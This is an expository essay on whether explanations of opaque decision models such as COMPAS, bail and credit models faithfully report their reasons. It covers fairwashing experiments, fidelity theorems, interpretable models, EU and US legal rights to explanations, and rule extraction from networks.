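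Rudin and colleagues' analysis is good evidence that ProPublica adjusted badly for age, but much weaker evidence about what else is in COMPAS. They lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse. After they removed the effect of age from the COMPAS scores, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained. The missing items could explain the rest, and some are closely related to social class, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. If adding race slightly improves predictions of the scores, race may be a proxy for answers like these. COMPAS could also use race even if adding it barely improves the predictions, because other features could be proxies for race. Rudin and colleagues accept that only Northpointe could verify their hypotheses.

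Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description for practitioners and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that the score may indeed depend nonlinearly on age. Northpointe also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the score began to appear. Their earlier finding that criminal history mattered little may therefore have come partly from counting charges instead of arrests.

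The same difficulty affects estimates of how much age matters. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, attributed roughly 60% of the violent score to age. Rudin and colleagues object that this analysis used linear models and lacked many of the questionnaire answers. If those answers are correlated with age, some of their influence will appear to come from age, just as some of age's influence can appear to come from race.

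### A bail model that used race

In the opposite mistake, a model uses race and its explanation does not. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) deliberately created such a case in *How do I fool you?* to see whether people would trust the model. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record had 37 features and was labeled "risky" if the defendant had fled or committed a new crime.

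Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. It was right on 83.28% of test cases. One rule labelled black men who did not pay rent as risky.

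They also prepared three explanations, each a set of rules that closely matched the model's outputs. Then 41 of the students each saw either one of these explanations or the model's own rules, and had to say whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Previous jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
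| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were very small. The 9.1% must be one student out of 11, the 70% seven out of 10, and the 88% probably eight out of nine. If the explanations had not affected trust, a random split of the students would produce a gap as wide as one in 11 against eight in nine less than once in a thousand times. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that leaving out race and gender increased trust, but not that adding the features students wanted increased it further, because the gap between 70% and 88% amounts to only one or two people. The students also cited race and gender in their written reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations and not causes,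 but most of those who saw an explanation without race and gender still trusted the model.

Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if it leads people to the wrong decision about whether to trust a model. By that definition, only explanations 1 and 3 are misleading. Explanation 2 had the highest fidelity of the three, but it still misdescribes the model because it includes previous jail time and missed court dates, which the model does not use. Students who saw it reached the same decision as those who saw the model's real rules because it happened to keep the two features they objected to.

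Removing race from the rules also changed few defendants' labels. Explanation 3 gives 98.2% of defendants the same label as the model does. If a court switched from the model to the explanation, any racial gap in the labels would probably remain, unless most of the changes fell on one small group. Finding out whether a model treats groups unequally requires comparing its outputs for those groups, as ProPublica did, because the features named in an explanation don't show this.

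Researchers call it "fairwashing" to defend an unfair model with an explanation that makes it look fair. An auditor who checked only fidelity would have approved explanation 3.

The researchers gave six other students a tool that let them explore different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the approach makes sense for this model because asking about race brings race into the explanation. With COMPAS, the same question could cause the first kind of mistake, because the answer would show different predictions for black and white defendants even if the score depended only on age and criminal history.

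### Perfect fidelity with a different feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove by example that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading (Theorem 3.1), meaning that its features would lead people to trust a model whose own features would make them distrust it. An explanation could therefore hide a model's use of race even without disagreements like those between explanation 3 and the model, which occurred in 1.8% of cases.

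Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first comes from a bell curve centred on 0, and the second is always equal to the first. People want the model to use x₁ and object to its using x₂. The model and the explanation are:

- B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise
- E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Because x₁ = x₂ on every input that occurs, x₁ is at least 0 exactly when x₂ is. The explanation E and the model B therefore give the same output on all these inputs, so the loss is always 0 and fidelity is 100%. Yet B uses only the feature people object to, while E uses only the one they want B to use.

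Because the two features always occur together, only an intervention can distinguish the two rules. On the made-up input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the explanation outputs 1 and the model outputs 0. If x₁ and x₂ came independently from the same bell curve, the model and the explanation would disagree half the time, so they are not functionally equivalent.

Anyone who can submit records to the bail model can test whether it uses race, without seeing its rules, by changing only the race on a defendant's record and checking whether the label changes. This test can't be run on COMPAS, which has no question about race. A tester could vary the answers about work or family one at a time, but would then have to decide which of them, if any, amount to using race.

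Theorem 3.1 depends on an exact duplicate, which real data rarely contain. Theorem 3.2 covers approximate proxies. In words, it says that a potentially misleading explanation with high fidelity exists if three things are true:

- Some readable explanation fits the model well, whatever features it uses.
- A model without the objectionable features could give nearly the same outputs, because the other features carry the same information.
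- Readable rules without those features can describe that second model almost as well as any readable rules can.

The theorem adds the errors from these three sources and counts the second one twice. Two models cannot disagree with each other more often than the sum of their disagreements with a third. The proof uses this fact to go from the original model to the one without the objectionable features and back again, and it adds the difference between them each time. Suppose the best readable explanation disagrees with the model on 1% of cases, the model without race disagrees with it on another 1%, and the third source adds nothing. The total is 1% + 2 × 1%, or 3%, so someone who accepts explanations with 95% fidelity would accept one that leaves out race.

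This condition is sufficient but not necessary for a misleading explanation to exist, and it does not guarantee that an ordinary explanation method will find one. In the bail experiment, the researchers deliberately kept race and gender out of the explanation. But when race has good proxies, rules that include race have little advantage over rules that omit it if a method selects only for fidelity.

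### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes from problems like these that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An interpretable model's own rules are the explanation, so there is no second model that could be unfaithful to it. This amounts to choosing what Zhou called a readable replacement, which is judged by its accuracy rather than its fidelity to another model.

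Rudin argues that opaque models often predict no better than interpretable ones when the data consist of meaningful features such as age and number of arrests, though better prediction is the usual argument for using them. Her main example is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further, saying that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even in place of a deep neural network.

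A simple rule also has practical advantages. Courts enter more than 130 items into COMPAS, and Rudin points out that if staff get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. The share is about 73% if there are 130 entries and errors are independent. A rule that needs only someone's age, sex and number of prior offences is much easier to check. A judge can also see what the rule leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and consider it separately.

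She suggests that governments could ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Such rules seem well justified for recidivism scores, where the simple alternative already exists. She adds that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if Northpointe published it, because it is opaque for commercial reasons, not because it is too complicated to follow. But publishing it would not make it fair. The three-rule model also relies on age and criminal history, so it too can produce racial gaps, though everyone could see where they came from.

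She also argues, less convincingly, against explanations on the grounds that they "cannot have perfect fidelity", because an explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal that model and make it unnecessary. She conflates two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation that carried out the same computation would indeed be the model, perhaps written more readably. But fidelity compares outputs, and in the proof of Theorem 3.1 the explanation has perfect fidelity while using a different feature from the model. Even an explanation that matched the model on every possible input could compute its outputs by different steps.

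Rudin makes the same distinction a few paragraphs later, when she warns that a surrogate with almost identical outputs "might use completely different features". Her point about COMPAS depends on this distinction, because if matching outputs guaranteed a matching computation, an accurate enough surrogate that used race would have shown that COMPAS used race.

If readable rules give the same outputs as an opaque model on every input the model will receive, an organisation can use the rules and discard the model. This helps with future decisions, but a defendant still won't know why the old model labelled him risky last year, which may matter if he has a legal right to the actual reasons.

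She also argues that an explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong 10% of the time, so nobody can trust it. That 10% is a minimum, because it covers only the cases where the outputs differ, and the explanation may also give the wrong reason where they match. It is therefore right about the model's reasons in at most 90% of cases, and possibly in none.

### Judging explanations by the predictions they yield

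Selbæk and Hammer replied to Rudin in September 2026, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that an accurate account of how a model uses its features should contain enough information to reconstruct its predictions. Many explanations consist of a curve for each feature that shows how the prediction changes with that feature. For a new case, Selbæk and Hammer read each feature's effect off its curve, add the effects and adjust only for the overall average. They then calculate R² between these results and the model's predictions on data held out from the explanation method.

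They tested four methods on 13 real data sets with four kinds of model. Curves made from SHAP scores did best, with an average R² of 0.80, and those from LIME did worst, with 0.54. Two methods that produce curves directly, partial dependence plots (0.70) and accumulated local effects (0.71), fell in between. The measure does respond to an explanation's content. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, SHAP's score fell to −0.42, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

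To address Rudin's claim, Selbæk and Hammer compared how well different predictors recovered the true outcomes. They used AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The opaque models averaged 0.917, an interpretable model that added up one curve per feature scored 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an opaque model with explanations works well, because users keep the opaque model's extra accuracy and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown. They add that this does not settle the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit and contest decisions.

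The result counts against the strongest version of Rudin's claim about accuracy, at least for this kind of interpretable model, although a difference of 0.017 is small. But it only weakly supports the explanations. The researchers attribute the remaining gap between the rebuilt predictors and the opaque models to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Separate curves cannot express interactions, so if the researchers are right, the explanations leave out what makes the opaque models more accurate. For example, the rule about black men who do not pay rent might lead a bail model to treat rent differently for black and white defendants, and separate curves for race and rent could not show this.

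The measure also does not show whether an explanation attributes the model's output to the right feature when another feature is a close proxy. In the example from Theorem 3.1, a correct explanation would have a curve for x₂ that jumps at 0 and a flat line for x₁. An explanation with the two swapped would make the same predictions on every case that occurs, so both would get a perfect R² of 1. A partial dependence plot would get this example right, because the method varies one feature at a time and records how the model's output changes, but its score would be just as high if it were wrong.

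Selbæk and Hammer come close to this problem when they warn against another way of rebuilding predictions from SHAP. The SHAP scores for a case always add up to the gap between the model's output for that case and its average output. A predictor that uses only these totals would therefore do equally well with invented scores, as long as the totals were right. Their own measure avoids this by using a separate curve for each feature. This works when the features vary independently, because a curve attached to the wrong feature would then give bad predictions, but it stops working as two features become duplicates.

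They anticipate the objection that an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons. They answer with a proof that, when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible summary of a model among all those with one curve per feature. They also estimate that, at the correlations typical of such data, departing from independence lowers R² by only 1% to 2%. Both points concern how well the explanation reproduces outputs. The proof also assumes independence, whereas race can be swapped for another feature only when the two are correlated.

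## When the law asks for the actual reasons

A lender can forecast its model's refusals using any rules that match the model's outputs, but the applicants it refuses may have a legal right to know the actual reasons. Two sets of reasons that have always led to the same decisions can still differ in the decisions they would lead to in future cases, in what an applicant can appeal against, and in whether they are lawful.

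### Two reasons for the same refusals

Suppose a town's parks office has decided 60 applications to hold evening events. It refused 12 and granted 48. Every event it refused would have used loudspeakers and drawn more than 500 people, and no event it granted would have done either. Two rules fit this record:

- Noise rule: refuse an event if it uses loudspeakers.
- Crowd rule: refuse an event if it will draw more than 500 people.

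The rules agree on all 60 past cases. The next application is for a silent candlelit vigil that will draw 800 people. The office must grant it under the noise rule and refuse it under the crowd rule.

Lawyers meet this problem whenever they argue from precedent. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe the usual principle that a court follows past decisions unless the new case differs significantly. Unlike the refused events, the vigil has no loudspeakers. That difference is decisive if the office was worried about noise but irrelevant if it was worried about crowds, so the organisers need to know the office's reasons before they can say whether the precedents apply.

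The reason for a refusal also determines what the applicant can usefully argue. A band refused because of noise can offer to play without amplifiers, but a band refused because of the size of its audience would have to limit ticket sales. If the office gives the wrong reason, the band will prepare an appeal that doesn't address the actual one.

Now suppose that the 12 refused events were all protests against the mayor, and that none of the others were. A rule against such protests fits the record as well as the other two rules do. A court might accept a limit on noise or crowds, but it would not accept a ban on criticising the mayor. The bail explanations that left out race hid a similar difference. Someone could expose the difference here by applying to hold a quiet protest against the mayor for 50 people.

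### Searching for the cases on which two readings disagree

Thinking of a case that separates the rules is easy in the parks example but much harder with a long statute. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, automate the search for formalisations, which are versions of a legal provision written as logical conditions that a computer can apply.

They illustrate the method with an invented provision. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The provision then lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has asked for erasure, without saying whether one is enough. Let b mean that there is a legal basis, p that the period has expired, and e that the person has requested erasure. The two readings of when the organisation may keep the data are:

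- A = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)
- B = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". A requires deletion on either ground, while B requires it only when both apply. The readings disagree in two of the eight possible combinations, those where b is true and exactly one of p and e is true. For example, if a hospital's retention period expired last month and the patient has not asked for erasure, the hospital must delete the records under A but may keep them under B.

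Each extra condition doubles the number of combinations, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. Vernie and Grabmair use a SAT solver, a program that searches for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. It works in a loop:

1. Find a combination on which the two formalisations give different answers.
2. Drop every condition that is not needed to force the disagreement.
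3. Exclude all the cases this pattern covers, and search again.

When the solver finds no more disagreements, it has proved that the list is complete. If it finds none at all, the two formalisations agree on every combination of the conditions compared, which a sample of test cases could not establish.

Vernie and Grabmair asked nine language models to formalise ten provisions of EU law, which gave them 360 pairs of formalisations to compare. Because the models had divided up the provisions differently, one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions that meant the same thing. The comparison ignored any finer detail that only one formalisation contained. In 304 pairs, the formalisations had enough in common for a useful comparison, and about half of these pairs were logically equivalent. The rest had between one and 58,283 disagreement patterns each, and this number was almost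 uncorrelated with how much structure the two formalisations shared (rank correlation 0.09).

Some disagreements came from mistakes by one model, but others came from the wording of the law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. The test case was a system sold to police forces that infers race from faces. Four models' formalisations banned it because they applied the exception only to lawfully acquired data, and four allowed it because they treated police use as an exception in its own right. The European Commission and civil society groups also read this clause differently.

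The method cannot reveal an error that both formalisations share. For a provision on unfair contract terms, the comparison revealed that one model wrongly required two conditions where either was enough. It did not reveal that this model and another had both got a different part of the article wrong, because the two agreed. Vernie and Grabmair warn that a correct outcome in one case is only weak evidence that a formalisation is correct as a whole. An auditor could run the same search on a surrogate and its target model, but would first have to write both as logical formulas, which is rarely practical for a large neural network.

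### The EU right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual profiling had led to a refusal.

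The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the company had used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the actual profiling had produced a different result from the one the company sent her, the company also had to explain the difference.

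High fidelity would not be enough to meet this standard. Suppose that Dun & Bradstreet's model relied on CK's address, and that a surrogate with 99% fidelity relied on her age, which is correlated with address among its customers. The surrogate might correctly predict her refusal, but an explanation based on it would misidentify the personal data the company had used. It would also be wrong about what would have changed the result. Even if the surrogate would have passed her had she been five years older, the model could still refuse her at that age.

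The company could avoid this problem by changing CK's data and running the actual model again. The answers would be right even if no one understood the model's internal steps. The judgment therefore seems to require more than fidelity on ordinary cases but less than mechanistic faithfulness, since the Court rejected a full description of the steps. An explanation has to identify the right inputs and, if it describes the effect of changing them, get that effect right.

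It is less clear how much the explanation must reveal about the way each input was used. The judgment refers to "which" data the company used. The Court's press release from the same day, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", but is not binding. The difference would matter for a model like the benefit networks, one of which appeared to use distance, but not in the way the rule required.

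CK also needs a way to check that the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should give her the formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice required less. If a company claims information is a trade secret or would expose other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This at least lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the model.

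Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

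A surrogate could not provide all of this, however closely it matched the model. If an official refuses a benefit after seeing a risk score, the applicant is entitled to know whether the official followed the score automatically, weighed it against other evidence or overruled it. Rules that reproduce the score do not show which of these the official did. Article 86 may require less explanation of the model itself than the GDPR judgment does, because its wording does not include "actually applied" or mention which data the system used. Courts will have to decide whether the "main elements" of a decision include the features behind a score.

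Article 86 formally already applies, although the main requirements for the high-risk systems it covers have been postponed to 2 December 2027. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the AI Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July, kept that general date. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, which are in Chapter III, but not Chapter IX, where the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation.

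The Article 86 right may have little practical effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part of Chapter III. The amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III applies, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, these provisions would leave people without an enforceable right under Article 86 until at least December 2027. The GDPR right applies in the meantime, but only to decisions that count as fully automated.

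### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors in that system, and it must not leave out a principal reason because the applicant would find it puzzling (the commentary's example is the age of a car).

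A notice based on a surrogate can break this rule even if the surrogate has 100% fidelity. Suppose a model scores the number of accounts an applicant has recently opened, and a surrogate gets the same outputs from the length of the applicant's credit history. The notice would then name a factor that the lender never scored. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An attribution method that correctly identified the main factors could therefore be enough, even though it would not reveal the model's thresholds.

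Even with a simple points system, more than one answer can be acceptable. The commentary allows a lender to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose someone scores 10 points for income and 12 for credit history. People who just passed average 20 and 18, so income is the larger shortfall (10 points against 6). All applicants average 22 and 30, so credit history is the larger shortfall (18 points against 12). An explanation can therefore name factors that the model scored, but rank them by a comparison that the lender chose and the model did not use.

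The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in Circular 2022-03 that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific and accurate reasons even if the technology is too opaque for them to identify those reasons easily. It also noted that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders cannot pick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason.

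The circulars are guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should check its current status first. The duty to describe the factors actually considered comes from the regulation and its official commentary, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### Right results and wrong reasons

Courts do not always insist on the original reasons. In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), a tax case, the US Supreme Court restated the rule that an appeal court must uphold a correct decision even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". If the correct result follows from the law and the established facts, sending the case back would only produce the same decision.

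The Supreme Court took a different approach to government agencies in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares while it was being reorganised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The SEC based this order on principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not support it. The SEC's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway. The Court refused to consider whether it did, because the SEC had not given that reason when it made the order.

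The SEC then reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order. The managers still lost, but the SEC could not use that experience to defend its first order, because it had not based that order on it.

*Chenery* and *Gowran* are consistent because they concern different powers. An appeal court can decide a question of law for itself, so it can replace a bad legal reason with a good one. Congress gave the SEC, not the courts, the job of judging what was fair in a reorganisation. If the SEC has not made that judgement, a court that supplied it would take over the SEC's role. For similar reasons, an appeal court cannot find a fact that only a jury may find.

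Suppose an agency uses an opaque model to refuse licences and gives no reasons. After an applicant sues, its engineers extract rules that match the model on 99% of cases. *Chenery* would be a serious obstacle to defending the refusal with those rules, because the agency did not rely on them when it decided. The 99% match would not affect this objection. But if the agency had adopted the same rules in advance and cited them in its decision, it could satisfy *Chenery* even if the model had used other features.

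*Chenery* therefore concerns the reasons an agency puts on record, which may differ from the process that led to the decision. American courts normally don't question officials about how they made up their minds unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court accepted that such a question could be lawful, but sent the decision back because the evidence showed that the stated reason was contrived. An agency that published a surrogate's rules while knowing that its model worked differently might face the same objection.

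### Justifying a decision and reporting how it was reached

Some legal philosophers hold that a justification need not describe how the judge reached the decision. Richard Wasserstrom, in *The Judicial Decision* (1961), distinguished how a judge arrives at a conclusion from how the judge justifies it. The American judge Joseph Hutcheson had admitted in 1929 that he often waited for a hunch about the right result before working out the legal grounds. On Wasserstrom's view, this need not make the judgment a bad one. Similarly, mathematicians assess a proof by checking its steps, whether or not its author first guessed the theorem.

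If the same is true of machine decisions, fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness may both be irrelevant. An official could use a model's recommendation as Hutcheson used his hunches, then write reasons based on the facts and the law. Anyone challenging the decision would challenge those reasons. Elena Esposito similarly argued in 2022 that the decision needs explaining, not the machine's internal processes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, also holds that people can explain decisions they make with the help of opaque systems, if the systems have the right role. He recommends against using AI in ways that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check its outputs.

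This view is persuasive when a person actually decides on the stated grounds and would reject a recommendation that those grounds could not support. It is much weaker when the model makes the decisions and someone adds reasons afterwards. A judge who gives a reason in one case is expected to follow it in the next, and other judges can hold the court to it. But if the parks office announces the noise rule while its model uses the crowd rule, the model will still reject the silent vigil, and the office will have to invent a new reason or admit that the old one was not its rule.

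A good justification for a decision also doesn't rule out that it was made on a forbidden ground. An employer might have an adequate reason for rejecting a black applicant, such as a missing qualification, yet have hired white applicants who lacked the same qualification. Discrimination law is concerned with the employer's actual reason for treating them differently. Regulation B and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment also concern what was actually considered or applied, rather than what could have justified the decision.

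### Legal experts and a model's reasons

If a justification and a report are different things, they need different tests. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) applied both kinds of test to the same explanations in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained a language model to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, using 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The model scored 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. They used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC learns which words it can hide without changing the prediction. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

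The researchers measured faithfulness by how the passages affected the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own prediction. Call this p(full) for the whole text, p(only) for the passages alone, p(without) for the text with the passages removed, and p(blank) for a text with every word hidden. As long as the whole text gives the highest confidence, their two measures amount to:

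sufficiency = [p(only) − p(blank)] / [p(full) − p(blank)]

comprehensiveness = [p(full) − p(without)] / [p(full) − p(blank)]

Suppose the model is 90% confident with the whole text and 50% confident with a blank one. If it is 80% confident with only the passages, they recover 30 of the 40 points, so sufficiency is 0.75. If its confidence falls to 60% without them, it loses 30 of the 40 points, so comprehensiveness is also 0.75.

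For the legal assessment, an expert read the passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. The expert saw only the passages and judged whether they supported that finding and whether they were enough to reach it.

| Source of the passages | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases in which the expert found them neither supportive nor sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
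| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not assessed |

The expert complained mainly that many passages were broken fragments, such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. A second expert, picking out passages by hand, chose whole paragraphs that told the story in order. These were sufficient far more often than MaRC's passages, though they contained fewer words in total.

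The extracted passages may still describe the model accurately, because the expert was asked whether they would justify finding a violation, not whether the model had used them. Suppose the model had learned that cases with many dates tend to involve long delays, and that long delays often violate the right to a fair trial. A fragment of a date would then accurately show what influenced the prediction, and the expert would still be right that it is not a legal reason. Conversely, a well-written paragraph about the delay would have satisfied the expert even if the model had not used it.

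The faithfulness scores do not settle the matter either. Namazov and colleagues describe them as strong, but ISR barely beat random passages on sufficiency. MaRC scored high partly because it searches for passages that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when removed, which is what the two measures test. When the researchers instead removed the highest-scoring words from all the cases and retrained the model, ISR did better than MaRC, and a simpler method did better than both.

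The extraction methods may also partly explain the fragments. The expert noticed that a highlighted passage sometimes left out key terms just before or after it. The model may have used the whole sentence while the method highlighted only part of it. The passage would then be an incomplete report of what the model used, as well as useless as a justification. A lawyer's opinion of the fragment cannot show whether this happened, but a researcher could test it by restoring the missing words, rewriting the sentence to describe a different fact, and checking whether the prediction changes.

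## Rules that agree on every possible case

Some rule extraction methods produce a surrogate that is functionally equivalent to its target, meaning that the two give the same output for every possible input. Any difference between them must then lie in the steps between input and output.

### A rule list read from a network's weights

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes a method that produces a surrogate whose rules agree with the network on every possible case. The method derives rules for each unit from the network's weights, then combines them. It relies on the fact that a ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs its total if positive and 0 otherwise, is a weighted sum of the inputs within certain groups of cases. The method works out those groups layer by layer until it has a list of the conditions under which the network answers "yes". The inputs must be categories, such as red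 or yellow, so engineers must first sort numerical inputs into bands.

Their example is a small network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Let r be 1 if it is red and 0 if it is yellow, and let s be 1 if it is medium or big and 0 if it is small. After some simplification, the network has two hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(3r + s − 3)
- h₂ = ReLU(r + s − 1)

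It answers "ripe" if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. NN2Rules turns this into a list:

1. If the tomato is red and big, it is ripe.
2. If the tomato is red and medium, it is ripe.
3. Otherwise, it is not ripe.

The list and the network give the same answers for all six kinds of tomato, but they reach them differently. Both hidden units output 1 for a medium or big red tomato and 0 for any other, so the network makes the same check twice when one check would be enough. Deleting either unit changes none of the six answers, and deleting both makes the network call every tomato unripe. Deleting either of the first two rules changes the answer for one kind of tomato from ripe to unripe and leaves the rest alone, which no deletion of hidden units can do. The list also exactly describes the smaller network that remains after one unit is deleted, so the list can't be used to tell whether a network makes the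 check once or twice.

NN2Rules takes the features in a fixed order to save computation. If colour comes first, a rule that mentions size must also mention colour. Suppose a network ignored colour and classified every big tomato as ripe. NN2Rules would produce one rule for big red tomatoes and another for big yellow ones. Lal and Mithal call this fragmentation and hope to reduce it. A grower who read both rules could work out that colour made no difference, but one who saw only the rule for his own tomato might think it did.

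The lists can be very long, even for networks with only nine hidden units. Across four standard data sets, they ranged from 182 rules for judging whether a car is acceptable to 12,802 for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Lal and Mithal also tried keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case. For nursery-school admissions, this removed 38 of the 280 rules and left fidelity at 98.5%, but fidelity was only 53.1% on the test cases the network got wrong. An engineer trying to understand the network's mistakes would need the rules that were removed.

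The full list of rules correctly predicts the effect of every possible change to the inputs. The customer who was refused a phone contract could use it to find exactly which changes to her data would have reversed the decision. But this does not show that the network works through the list. The income data allow 108,864 different inputs, and a table of the network's answers to all of them would match the network just as perfectly. Nobody would suppose that a network with nine hidden units looks up its answers in such a table.

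### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Philosophers and linguists had a similar dispute about grammar. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark. One teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and the other from a more streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposes that the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, although he admits the real ones differ in places. The boys from both schools end up speaking alike.

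Both grammars fit, or correctly describe, the speech of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. For Quine, guiding is causal, and a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but guide none of them. The list from NN2Rules fits the network perfectly in this sense, but it is not yet known whether anything like it guides the network.

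Quine objected to a third possibility, which he attributed to Noam Chomsky and his followers. In their view, native speakers follow rules without being able to state them, so they can be using one of two equivalent grammars rather than the other. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes as largely or entirely inaccessible to consciousness.

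Quine asked what evidence could show which grammar a speaker tacitly knows. Suppose one grammar builds a phrase ABC by joining AB to C, and an equivalent grammar joins A to BC. In "looked up the word", for instance, "up" might belong with "looked" or with "the word". Quine thought that asking native speakers which grouping is real would not help, because linguists do not yet know what they would be asking.

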